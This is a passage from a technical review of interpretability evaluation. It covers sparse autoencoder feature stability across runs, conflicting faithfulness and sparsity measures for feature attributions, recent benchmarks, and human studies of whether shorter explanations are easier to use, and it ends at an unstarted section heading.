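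The fully random decoder is more troubling because an autoencoder whose directions never changed still achieved most of the improvement over guessing, which scores 0.5 on the probing test. With more than 70,000 features, some will track a concept by chance. A probing score therefore means little unless researchers also report a random dictionary's score.

A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct its input well without learning the right features. Korznikov and colleagues generated data from 3,200 known features, some far more common than others, and tested TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, but not L1. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the true features while the others recovered 7% to 9%, mainly the most common ones. TopK's advantage didn't carry over to Gemma-2-2B, where randomised versions came close to it too.

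### Agreement between training runs

If a sparse autoencoder's dictionary lists features that the model really has, training the autoencoder again should produce a similar list. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random starting weights between runs. For Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of 131,000 features, two runs shared 30% of their features. For Pythia-160M, with 32,000 features, two runs shared 42%, and across nine runs about 35% of the features in a dictionary appeared in no other run. Autoencoders trained with L1 shared more features across runs than those trained with TopK.

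Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how stable each feature was across runs on GPT-2. They counted a feature as stable if at least 95% of the other runs contained a close match (cosine similarity of 0.7 or more) and as unstable if at most 5% did.

| Scheme | Active features | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
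| L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |

L1 has the worst reconstruction and by far the most repeatable features. Its features are still more repeatable than TopK's when the two explain nearly the same variance, so worse reconstruction is not the only reason. But L1 needs 91 active features to reach that level and TopK needs only 32, so the choice depends on whether a reader cares more about a short list of features or a repeatable one. Within TopK, shorter lists were also more repeatable, the opposite of what Schaaf and colleagues found for their shortest trees.

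Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features from different runs occupy much the same region of the activation space, but each run divides that region along different directions, so an unstable feature isn't necessarily noise. Removing these features had little effect on the language model's predictions. They were also active less often than stable ones, and their descriptions more often concerned spelling or punctuation. More training reduced their number, but about 8% of TopK's features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

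Agreement between runs distinguished a trained model from a random one, unlike automated interpretability scores. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, but the interpretability scores could still be high. They also combined features from several runs, kept the ones most likely to reappear and briefly retrained the result. The resulting dictionary was more stable than a standard one and explained nearly the same variance, but it required training several autoencoders.

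## Shared benchmarks for feature attributions

A feature attribution gives each input feature a score for its part in one prediction. For a rejected loan application, it might attribute 60% of the rejection to missed payments and 25% to a high balance. Researchers can compute attributions for almost any network, and have built benchmarks that score many explanation methods with the same measures, as SAEBench does for sparse autoencoders and MIB does for circuits. These benchmarks rank explanation methods on a fixed network, so they are harder to use for comparing penalties, because every penalty produces a different network.

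### How concentrated the scores are

Let $\phi_j$ be the score of feature $j$ and let $p_j = |\phi_j| / \sum_k |\phi_k|$ be its share of the total. Three measures of simplicity use only these shares:

- **Entropy** is $-\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$. It is 0 when one feature has the whole score and $\ln d$ when all $d$ features have equal shares, so lower is simpler.
- **Gini sparseness** measures how unequal the shares are. With the shares sorted from smallest to largest, it is $1 - \frac{2}{d}\sum_k p_{(k)}\left(d - k + \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$. It is 0 for equal shares and $1 - 1/d$ when one feature has everything, so higher is simpler.
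- **The threshold count** is the number of features whose share exceeds a chosen level.

Suppose attribution A has shares of 0.76, 0.08, 0.08 and 0.08, and attribution B has shares of 0.50, 0.50, 0 and 0.

| Measure | A | B | Simpler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.81 | 0.69 | B |
| Gini sparseness | 0.51 | 0.50 | A |
| Features above 0.10 | 1 | 2 | A |
| Features above 0.05 | 4 | 2 | B |

Researchers can calculate all of these without running the network, so an attribution that gives its whole score to a feature the network ignores gets a perfect result.

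### Checking the scores against the network

Researchers test an explanation's faithfulness by changing the input and observing the network's output. Let $s(x)$ be the network's score for the answer being explained, such as the probability of the predicted class. To remove a feature, they replace its value with a baseline, such as zero or the feature's average.

Two of the tests take a list of features $R$, often the few with the highest attribution scores, and measure how much the network's score falls. Sufficiency keeps only the listed features, so a smaller fall, $s(x) - s(x^{R})$, is better. Comprehensiveness removes them, so a larger fall, $s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R})$, is better. Both resemble the tests that keep or remove a circuit.

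The other two use the scores themselves. Faithfulness correlation removes random sets of features, all of the same size, and correlates the fall in the network's score with the sum of the removed features' attributions. Infidelity draws random changes $I$ to the input and measures how badly the attributions predict their effect:

$$\mathbb{E}_I\left[\left(\Delta_I - \sum_j \phi_j I_j\right)^2\right]$$

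Subtracting $I$ from the input lowers the network's score by $\Delta_I$, and the sum is the fall that the attributions predict.

These tests can conflict even on a very small model. Suppose the model outputs the larger of two inputs, both inputs equal 1, and the baseline is 0.

| Inputs named | Output with only these | Output without these | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
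| One | 1 | 1 | 0 (pass) | 0 (fail) |
| Both | 1 | 0 | 0 (pass) | 1 (pass) |

Naming one input is enough if the explanation is meant to show that this input alone would produce the output, but not if it is meant to list what the output depends on, because the output stays at 1 when that input is removed. People who prefer short explanations will tend to favour the sufficiency test, and their preference then looks like a finding about faithfulness.

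Numerical scores have the same difficulty. If infidelity is measured by removing one input at a time, the output never changes, so the best attribution gives both inputs a score of 0. If it is measured by removing the first input, the second, or both, with equal probability, the best attribution gives each input 1/3. Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over every order in which the features could be added, give each input 1/2. Faithfulness correlation is undefined when inputs are removed one at a time, because the output never varies.

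Shanklin and colleagues construct a larger example, in which three tests each rank a different attribution highest for the same prediction. The model has four yes-or-no features. For this prediction, all four are on and the score is 20. Turning a feature on never lowers the score, so the disagreement between the tests doesn't depend on the model behaving erratically.

| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
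|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Bold marks the best result in each column. The infidelity metric changes one feature at a time, and the attribution in the top row gives the exact effect of each change. But that attribution's top two features alone support only 1 of the 20 points.

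### Three choices inside every test

Shanklin and colleagues write their three-part description of a test, which also fits fidelity scores, as a formula:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\left[\ell(\omega; s)\right]$$

Here $\nu$ determines which changed inputs $\omega$ to compare with the original, $\ell$ assesses the network's response to each, and $\mathcal{A}$ combines the results. They rewrite eight published tests in this form, including these four:

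| Test | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Keep the named features | Smaller fall is better | Mean |
| Comprehensiveness | Remove the named features | Larger fall is better | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | Remove random sets of one size | Pair each fall with the summed attributions | Correlation |
| Infidelity | Apply random changes | Squared error of the predicted change | Mean |

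Another of the eight, the area over the perturbation curve, removes the top feature, then the top two, and so on. It assesses each step the same way comprehensiveness does and differs only in what it compares.

Each rewritten version ranks explanations exactly as the original test does, which suggests that the disagreements don't come from poor estimates. Shanklin and colleagues hold that an attribution's scores alone don't determine what is being claimed. The same scores could be a prediction of what happens when each feature changes, a ranking, or a way to pick out the top few, and which one applies has to be decided by how the explanation is used.

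Their lending case study examines a procedure proposed by Nair and colleagues at Wells Fargo for choosing which reasons to give rejected applicants. The procedure compares an applicant with an approved reference profile and uses Shapley values to divide the difference in score among groups of features. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the reference should lie near the approval threshold, since the notice sent to the applicant is meant to show where the application fell short. The procedure allows this, but the published example uses a strong applicant, at the favourable 75th percentile of every feature.

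The purpose of the notice doesn't settle every choice. Suppose a short credit history and high credit use together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has an effect alone. A past delinquency adds 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values give the two interacting factors 2 each, so a notice with two reasons would list the delinquency and the inquiries. But correcting either interacting factor would have lowered the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. Measuring the effect of correcting each factor alone would capture this, but it fails when either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty, because correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, as in the example with the larger of two inputs.

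### Which measures agree in practice

A benchmark could ignore the conflicts if they were rare. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement on models that read scanned documents. It applied 13 explanation methods to four models on eight datasets and scored the results with 17 measures. The tasks included classifying documents and labelling the words on receipts.

Five faithfulness measures, including sufficiency, faithfulness correlation and the area over the perturbation curve, correlated strongly with one another. Infidelity correlated with none of the others and gave almost the same value to nearly every method, so it could hardly rank them. Monotonicity, a pass-or-fail test of whether the output changes steadily as features are removed, nearly always gave a fail because even the slightest noise breaks the pattern. Saifullah and colleagues judge both infidelity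 and monotonicity unsuitable for this setting.

Three of the four measures of simplicity, including entropy and Gini sparseness, correlated moderately with each other (0.54 to 0.66). The fourth, effective complexity, correlated very weakly with entropy and Gini sparseness and not at all with the third measure. It is also the only one of the four that requires running the network. How short an explanation looks may therefore have little to do with how many features the network needs.

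Most of the faithfulness measures remove features and measure how the output changes, so their strong agreement is less reassuring than it seems. Occlusion, which slides a window over the input and removes the part under it, was the best method overall. Saifullah and colleagues used the same feature groups and baselines to compute the attributions and to score them, which favours methods that work by removal.

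*Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) reports the same overlap in a benchmark of 32 datasets. It compares three methods on logistic regression, random forests and boosted trees. Feature ablation replaces one feature at a time with its average and records the change in the model's output. LIME fits a small linear model to the predictions around one input, and Kernel SHAP estimates Shapley values.

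One of their faithfulness measures, the faithfulness estimate, checks whether attributions match the changes that follow when features are perturbed. This is nearly how feature ablation computes its scores, and its results were often between 0.98 and 1. A second measure, selectivity, removes features in order of importance and gives lower values to better explanations. For models with F1 scores between 0.60 and 0.65, on inputs that all the models classified correctly, the averages were:

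| Method | Faithfulness estimate | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | 0.91 | 0.52 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| LIME | 0.03 | 0.52 |

The methods range from nearly perfect to useless on one measure but are tied on the other. Pereira and colleagues recommend selectivity as the fairer way to compare feature ablation with the other methods.

Their complexity results have a simpler cause, the number of features in the dataset, which had a correlation of 0.71 with the entropy of an attribution. The maximum entropy for $d$ features is $\ln d$, which is 1.39 for their smallest dataset, with 4 features, and 7.48 for their largest, with 1,776. An attribution spread evenly over 10 of the 1,776 features has an entropy of 2.30, so it counts as more complex than one spread evenly over all 4 features of the smallest dataset.

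Dividing by $\ln d$ reverses the order, giving 1 and 0.31. The normalised value is a better measure of how selective a method is, but a reader still has to consider ten features instead of four. Averages over different datasets can therefore mislead with or without this division. Comparing penalties on a single dataset avoids the problem because the number of features stays the same.

### Rebuilding the network from its explanation

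Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, propose a different test. If an explanation describes how a network uses its features, one should be able to rebuild the network's predictions from it. They compare SHAP and LIME with two methods that produce a curve for each feature. A partial dependence plot (PDP) shows the average prediction when one feature takes each possible value, and accumulated local effects (ALE) build a similar curve from small changes within the range of the data.

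Selbæk and Hammer make a prediction for a new input by reading each feature's effect from its curve and adding the effects up. They turn SHAP and LIME scores, which are for single predictions, into curves by averaging them within up to 20 ranges of each feature's values. They fit only an overall level, so that a second learner can't add to the result's accuracy. They then calculate the sum's $R^2$ against the model's own predictions on held-out data.

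On 13 real datasets and four model families, SHAP averaged 0.80, ALE 0.71, PDP 0.70 and LIME 0.54. Rescaling each curve by one fitted multiplier raised LIME to 0.76 but SHAP only to 0.82. Most of LIME's deficit therefore came from the size of its scores, because LIME shrinks its local weights.

Selbæk and Hammer also compared this measure with established ones in 1,040 cells, each combining one dataset, one model family and one split of the data. Within a cell, every measure ranks the same four methods on the same model. The correlations in the table are between each measure and the rebuilding score. For the last two columns, they deliberately damaged explanations, by either adding noise or shuffling the values along each curve, and counted how often each measure rated the intact version better; guessing would score 0.5.

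| Measure | Correlation within cells | Correlation over all cells | Prefers intact to noisy | Prefers intact to shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding score | – | – | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Infidelity | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.76 | 0.35 |
| Entropy | 0.00 | −0.09 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Gini sparseness | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.29 |

The two measures of simplicity usually gave the damaged explanation a better score. Selbæk and Hammer suggest that noise tends to inflate a feature at random, which concentrates the scores. Infidelity worked well with noise but usually gave the shuffled version a better score, probably because shuffling keeps the sizes of the effects and only attaches them to the wrong feature values.

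Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge that damaging the original attributions, rather than the curves, might change the order of the measures. Even then, a faithfulness measure that prefers a shuffled explanation would still be at fault. Entropy and Gini sparseness were never meant to measure faithfulness, so their results are instead a reason not to assume that sparser explanations are better.

The rebuilding test can also show whether any sum of separate feature effects could have succeeded. Selbæk and Hammer define the additive share as

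$$R^2_{\text{add}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(f(X) - f_{\text{add}}(X))^2\right]}{\operatorname{Var}(f(X))}$$

where $f$ is the model and $f_{\text{add}}$ is the sum of its centred PDP curves plus its average prediction. They prove that when the features are independent, no other sum of one-feature curves comes closer to the model.

If the model again returns the larger of two inputs, but each input is now independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, the output has a variance of 3/16. The best additive approximation predicts 1/4 when both inputs are 0, 3/4 when one is 1, and 5/4 when both are 1. Each prediction is off by 1/4, so the mean squared error is 1/16 and the additive share is 2/3. An $R^2$ of 0.65 is therefore nearly the best an additive explanation can achieve for this model, but it would be poor for a model that simply adds its inputs.

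The ceiling doesn't hold when features are dependent, as real features usually are. On the real datasets, 48% of the results for methods other than PDP exceeded it. To detect dependence, Selbæk and Hammer fit a multiplier for each PDP curve and see whether accuracy improves. On synthetic data with independent features, the relative gain was within 0.4% of zero for three of the four model families. At a correlation of 0.85 between features, it was 59% for neural networks but 4% for random forests. The check can therefore detect dependence, but the size of the gain isn't comparable between model families.

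### Adversarial training and concise attributions

None of these benchmarks varies the training scheme while holding everything else fixed. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues proposed changing the training scheme in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2020), which Selbæk and Hammer cite for Gini sparseness. Adversarial training trains the network on inputs shifted slightly in the direction that most increases its error, so that it learns to resist such shifts.

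There is a simple reason to expect shorter attributions from this in a linear model. If the score is $\sum_i w_i x_i$ and every feature can shift by up to $\varepsilon$, the worst possible shift lowers the score by

$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|.$$

This is $\varepsilon$ times the L1 penalty. Roughly, a feature is worth using only if each unit of its weight helps the prediction by more than the $\varepsilon$ of extra exposure it adds. Features with a weak but real connection to the label tend to get zero weight, and therefore zero attribution. The argument applies to a deep network only to the extent that the network is nearly linear around each input.

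The 2026 results raise the standard of evidence for an effect of adversarial training, although they don't test that effect. A rise in Gini sparseness could mean that the network relies on fewer features or that the attribution method describes the network less well. In Selbæk and Hammer's experiment, noise alone raised the score in most cases. A convincing comparison would use a faithfulness measure that works on both networks and show that faithfulness held steady while sparseness rose.

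### A better score or a different network

Finding such a measure is difficult. Suppose a penalty halves a network's log-odds on every input and changes nothing else. The network classifies every case as before, and the attributions also halve. If the tests use log-odds, the results might be as follows:

| Measure | Before | After | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 2 | 1 | Better |
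| Comprehensiveness | 4 | 2 | Worse |
| Infidelity | 1.00 | 0.25 | Better |
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.60 | 0.60 | None |
| Entropy | 1.50 | 1.50 | None |

Infidelity has fallen by three-quarters because it squares the errors, but the explanation is no better or worse. L2 penalties often shrink a network's outputs, so this could easily happen in a real comparison. Differences in scale may also be why infidelity's correlation with the rebuilding score fell from 0.43 within cells to 0.12 when Selbæk and Hammer pooled different models and datasets.

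Benchmarks often avoid the problem by converting results to ranks. Saifullah and colleagues ranked the 13 methods separately for each model and dataset, then averaged the ranks, because the raw values vary in scale. Ranking is sound for choosing a method, but if a penalty doubled the faithfulness of every method, the ranks would stay the same and the benchmark would show no effect.

Using a correlation removes the effect of scale, but the result still depends on how close the network is to linear. In a linear network, the fall in the output after removing any set of features equals the sum of their separate effects, so a good attribution method gets a faithfulness correlation of 1. A penalty that makes a network more linear therefore tends to raise the correlation. If the aim is a network that a list of attribution scores can describe, the penalty has worked. But it would be a mistake to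 credit the attribution method for the increase, or to conclude that the scores are now more informative, when the network has only become simpler.

The choice of model can affect scores more than the choice of explanation method. In Selbæk and Hammer's results on real data with fitted multipliers, PDP scored 0.85 on random forests and 0.76 on support vector machines. Within any one model family, PDP and SHAP scores differed by at most 0.03.

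Smoother models don't always score better, either. On synthetic data with a correlation of 0.85 between features, PDP without fitted multipliers scored about 0.9 on the two kinds of tree ensemble, 0.62 on support vector machines and 0.54 on neural networks, although the last two have smoother outputs. Selbæk and Hammer also excluded one real dataset because PDP's very poor result on its support vector machine dominated the averages.

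Those models came from different families and could differ in accuracy. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, compared models of similar accuracy. They trained 85 models on each of two datasets and kept those whose squared error was within 15% of the best, which left 16 for California house prices and 27 for wine quality. They then shifted each feature by the same amount and correlated the size of its attribution with the change in the model's prediction.

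On the wine data, the average correlation for SHAP ranged from 0.20 to 0.35 across models. Averaged over all 27 models, the correlation was 0.29 for SHAP and 0.31 for LIME. So switching to another model of similar accuracy could change the result several times as much as switching the explanation method. None of the 2026 benchmarks compares penalties, and this is the closest they come. Every surviving model was an ensemble of trees, and no neural network was accurate enough to be kept.

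### Unnatural inputs and misleading labels

Removing features can produce inputs unlike any in the network's training data, such as a patient with a normal temperature and a heart rate of zero. The output may then change because the input is strange rather than because the network has lost useful information. This makes networks trained with different penalties harder to compare, since a penalty can alter how a network behaves far from its training data. Selbæk and Hammer suspect, but did not test, that this explains PDP's low scores on smooth models, which can give extreme outputs for combinations of features that never occur, whereas a tree's predictions stay within the range it learned.

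Saifullah and colleagues try to choose baselines that cause less of this disruption. They replace 10%, 25%, 40% or 80% of the features at random with each candidate baseline and measure how much accuracy the model loses. They keep the baseline with the smallest average loss, reasoning that all the candidates remove information, so any extra loss probably comes from unnatural inputs. For one model, they chose a mask token for text and the average image for pictures.

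The reasoning has a gap, because a baseline can also do little harm by leaving information in place. For example, replacing a nearly white patch of a page with a nearly white average removes almost nothing. And if researchers choose a separate baseline for each penalty, they no longer test the networks in the same way. Using the same baseline for all the networks, then repeating the comparison with several others, would at least show whether the ranking of penalties depends on the baseline.

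Another remedy, ROAR, removes features from the training data and trains a new network on what remains, so that the network has seen inputs with missing features before it is tested on them. But the new network may learn to use features that the original did not use, so ROAR shows what information the data contain rather than what the original network used.

Some benchmarks avoid removing features by checking attributions against known correct answers. These answers can come from people who mark the relevant words or from synthetic data whose formula is known. Both kinds of label describe the task, and a network may solve the task in another way. In a collection of documents from the tobacco industry, Saifullah and colleagues found that words such as "Tobacco" and "Cigarette" often received high attribution scores in unrelated document classes. A person marking relevant words would probably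 leave these out, so an attribution that included them would score lower on the benchmark even if the network relied on them.

Regularisation makes this mismatch more likely. Suppose synthetic labels depend on eight features, three of them only weakly, and a strong L1 penalty leaves a network that uses only the other five. A faithful attribution gives the three weak features zero, which the benchmark counts as errors. A faithful attribution for an unpenalised network that uses all eight could get a perfect score. The penalty would then appear to have made explanations less faithful, although both attributions were correct for their networks.

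### Repairs for comparing penalties

Shared benchmarks are still defensible because, without them, researchers can choose whichever measure suits their method, and nobody can tell whether two results conflict. The shared benchmarks showed that monotonicity and infidelity fail on documents, and tests using deliberate damage showed that sparseness is a weak sign of quality. These findings depended on comparing many methods on the same data with published settings. The conflict between sufficiency and comprehensiveness is also less of a problem once researchers state what their explanations are for.

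Deliberately damaging attributions could also help when comparing penalties. The test assumes only that an explanation with added noise is worse than the original, so it doesn't require knowing the correct explanation. A researcher could damage the attributions for each penalised network and discard any measure that does not score the damaged version as worse for every network. A measure that works on an unpenalised network might fail on a heavily penalised one whose output barely responds to any feature.

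Comparing the additive share with the rebuilding score could help distinguish better attributions from a network that is easier to describe. Suppose a penalty raises the rebuilding score from 0.60 to 0.80. If the additive share also rises, from 0.65 to 0.85, the explanations fall 0.05 short of it both with and without the penalty, and the improvement comes from a network that is easier to describe. If the additive share is 0.85 both with and without the penalty, the attributions themselves have improved. This test is weaker when features are dependent, so it should be reported with the check on fitted multipliers.

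Spieker and colleagues propose a test that compares networks directly. When an attribution method ranks different features highest for two models, each model should respond more strongly to its own top feature than the other model does. With SHAP, the top features differed in 10% of comparisons on the housing data and 12% on the wine data. In 76% and 66% of those cases, respectively, the models did not show the expected difference in behaviour, which is close to the result for random attributions.

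LIME almost never gave different top features on the wine data, which could mean that one feature dominates or that LIME fails to show the differences between models. The SHAP result is a reason for caution in a study of penalties. If an L1 network and an L2 network appear to rely on different features, shifting those features in both networks is an easy way to check whether they do.

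## Whether people find shorter explanations easier to use

Path length, feature counts and entropy are calculated without testing readers. Researchers use them because they expect a shorter explanation to take less effort, but the effort depends on what the reader is trying to do. A reader may want to work out what a model will predict, catch a wrong prediction, or decide how far to rely on the model. The clinicians who commented on the sepsis and HIV trees were instead judging whether the trees looked plausible. In controlled experiments, shorter explanations have mostly helped people work out predictions.

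### Longer rules and new concepts

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, wrote sets of rules by hand and varied their length and structure. Participants read that the rules came from a machine learning system that recommended meals or medicines to aliens, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Each rule linked conditions, such as "rainy and grumpy", to types of food or drug. There were three tasks:

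- **Simulation:** choose a recommendation that follows from the rules.
- **Verification:** check whether a given recommendation follows from them.
- **Counterfactual:** decide whether changing one observation would change whether the recommendation is correct.

Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people online, 150 for each of six experiments. They analysed the results of 367, having excluded the rest mainly for failing the practice questions. Three experiments were about meals and three about medicines. For each topic, one experiment varied the length of the rule set (2, 5 or 10 rules, with 2 or 5 terms in each recommendation). Another varied the number of new concepts, which are combinations of conditions that several rules share (1, 3 or 5), and the third varied how often each condition appeared (2 to 5 times).

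The table shows the estimated effect of adding one of each. Participants rated difficulty from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very hard).

| Addition | Extra seconds: meals | Extra seconds: medicines | Extra difficulty: meals | Extra difficulty: medicines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rule | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| One term per recommendation | 1.6 | 2.4 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| One new concept | 5.9 | 6.0 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
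| One repetition of each condition | 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

Going from 2 rules to 10 therefore adds about 9 seconds, while going from one new concept to five adds about 24. The effect of repetition on time could be chance. After correction for the number of tests, the effect of length on time was significant for only one of the two domains. (The text says it was meals, but the p-values in the table are smaller for medicines.)

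None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because they told participants to put accuracy before speed, so harder explanations slowed people down instead of causing errors. Excluding people who failed the practice questions probably also hid some errors. The difficulty ratings mostly followed the response times. However, participants had a reason to dislike slow questions, because finishing sooner raised their hourly pay.

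The type of task mattered more than the length of the rules. Counterfactual questions took 9 to 21 seconds longer than simulation questions, and people got more of them wrong.

Naming a new concept and defining it once made people 8 to 13 seconds slower than spelling it out in every rule that used it, even though the named version had shorter rules. In these experiments, a new concept added as much time as five or six extra rules. This is a problem for path length, which counts a test on an unfamiliar derived feature as one step. For example, the trees for the power grid could test the sine of a generator's angle, which may not slow an electrical engineer but would slow most other readers.

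### Following a tree by hand

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, had people run three kinds of model themselves: a decision tree, logistic regression and a neural network with one hidden layer of three units. Each person worked out a yes-or-no prediction for one input, then said what the model would predict after a small change to that input. Guessing would be right half the time on either question. The table gives the share of correct answers among the 930 people analysed.

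| Model | Original input | Changed input | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

The question about the changed input favoured trees because people could trace a new route through the tree. For the other two models, they saw only their earlier calculations, with no boxes for new ones.

Slack and colleagues also counted the operations a computer performs to make each prediction. In their two worked examples, a path with 5 tests takes 17 operations and a path with 10 takes 32. Each test adds three operations and the leaf adds two, so for a tree this count ranks inputs in the same order as path length. People took longer as the number of operations rose for all three models, but their accuracy fell clearly only for trees.

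This is the most direct evidence that path length measures something readers experience. However, it comes from plots, with no estimate of how much each extra test reduces accuracy. The number of operations also rose with the number of features in the dataset, so some of the longer paths belonged to trees that differed in other ways.

Readers' mistakes add to the tree's own disagreements with the network. Suppose a tree has a fidelity of 0.90 and people follow it correctly 77% of the time. If the two kinds of error are independent, a reader's answer to a yes-or-no question matches the network's with probability

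$$0.77 \times 0.90 + 0.23 \times 0.10 = 0.72.$$

If people followed a shorter tree with a fidelity of 0.85 correctly 90% of the time, their predictions would match the network's 78% of the time. The shorter tree could give readers a better idea of what the network will predict than a more faithful tree that they follow less accurately. Comparisons of penalties can't show this, because they measure fidelity with a computer that follows every tree perfectly.

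A smaller study, in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), also found an advantage for trees over a small network. People were faster with a tree or a list of rules, and rated both as easier to use and interpret. This supports using trees as a format, but doesn't show how long they should be.

### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

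Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested simulation, reliance and error correction separately. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments, nearly all of them with help from a linear model. The small model used two features:

$$\text{price} = \$350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + \$1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - \$260{,}000$$

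The large model used eight features. Some participants saw the formula and others saw only its output. On typical apartments, everyone with a model saw the same rounded prediction, so any difference in behaviour came from how the model was presented.

**Simulation.** In two experiments, participants guessed the model's prediction before seeing it. People who saw the two-feature formula made smaller errors than the other groups (t = −12.1 and −10.4). A t value is a difference divided by its standard error, and values beyond about 2 in either direction are unlikely to be chance. People who saw the eight-feature formula made the largest errors (t = 8.0 and 7.2). The published analysis of the first experiment implies that showing the formula helped a lot when it had two features (t of about 7) but slightly hurt when it had eight (t of about 2).

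**Reliance on typical cases.** The model was more accurate than the participants on average, so they would have done better by copying it. People who saw the small model's formula did not follow the predictions significantly more closely than people who saw only the large model's output (p = 0.50, 0.63 and 0.38 in three experiments). The third experiment also measured weight of advice, which is the change from a person's first estimate to their final one, divided by the gap between their first estimate and the model's prediction. Someone who moves from \$1.0 million to \$1.2 million when the model predicts \$1.4 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. Weight of advice did not differ significantly between the two groups either (p = 0.21).

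These comparisons change both the number of features and whether people see the formula, but the appendix reports their effects separately. The number of features had no significant effect on how closely people followed the model. People who saw the formula deviated more from the model's predictions in the first experiment (p = 0.016) but gave its advice more weight in the third (p = 0.001).

**Correcting mistakes.** One apartment had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. Both models priced it at about \$1.5 million, which was too high, because they add a large sum for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. A careful reader should therefore estimate a price well below the prediction. The table compares people who saw a formula with people who didn't.

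| Experiment | Correction by people who saw the formula | p |
|---|---|---|
| 1: New York prices | Smaller | 0.003 |
| 2: prices scaled down | Smaller | < 0.001 |
| 3: own estimate first | No clear difference | 0.85 |
| 4: no warning | Smaller | < 0.001 |
| 4: warning about the unusual layout | No clear difference | 0.996 |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the odd layout. This would explain why the disadvantage disappeared when people had already studied the apartment on their own or received a warning. Reducing the number of features did not clearly solve the problem, since it still appeared in the fourth experiment, which used only the two-feature model.

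In three of the four experiments, the presentation that was best for simulation was worse than a hidden formula for catching mistakes. Researchers who chose a measure of simplicity by how well people could simulate the model would therefore have chosen the wrong one for a doctor who needs to notice bad predictions. This evidence comes from members of the public using linear models. A tree might distract people less because it shows only a few tests for any one case, but these experiments didn't include trees.

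### Which count to penalise

In *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior* (2018), Lage, Ross and colleagues optimised people's response times directly rather than choosing a count in advance. For each dataset, they trained 500 decision trees and kept only those above an accuracy threshold. Machine learning researchers simulated one tree at a time, and an algorithm used their response times to choose the next tree to test.

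After ten rounds, people were faster on both datasets. The search had arrived at a tree with the fewest nodes and shortest paths for the mushroom data, and one with the fewest features for the census data, where the task was to predict income. Lage and colleagues conclude that different counts may matter for different datasets. They also found that the best tree by one count could rank far down by another.

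Some of this difference could be luck, because there was only one search for each dataset. The screen may also have contributed, because it listed the value of every feature in the tree, so people had a shorter list to search when the tree had fewer features.

We can't separate the effects of node count and path length in the mushroom result, because the chosen tree was best on both. The two should matter for different tasks. Path length suits simulating one prediction, as Wu and colleagues argued, but someone checking the whole tree for mistakes has to read every branch, so node count is more relevant. The rule sets in the alien experiments are closer to the second case, because people had to search the list for the rule that applied. The number of features matters most when every feature is used in every prediction, as in the apartment formulas.

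Readers can also learn too little about the model from a very short tree, as Schaaf and colleagues found with their one-test mushroom tree. And people don't always prefer short explanations. Lage and colleagues cite a case in which doctors preferred longer trees.

Recent work still uses path length as a substitute for human studies. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (2026) compares two rule-based systems that play the video game Seaquest. One checks an average of 23.6 conditions per decision, and the other checks 2.5 to 3. The paper says the smaller figure is well within the human working memory limit of about seven items, and cites the 2019 alien experiments in support. Those experiments didn't establish such a limit, since accuracy didn't drop significantly even with ten rules. The smaller count also leaves out the neural networks that carry out the chosen actions.

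*ReShap* (2026) describes a study in which 50 people predicted the moves of a decision tree playing Ms. Pac-Man. They all worked with the same tree, so the study can't show whether a shorter one would have been easier to use.

### Language models as stand-in readers

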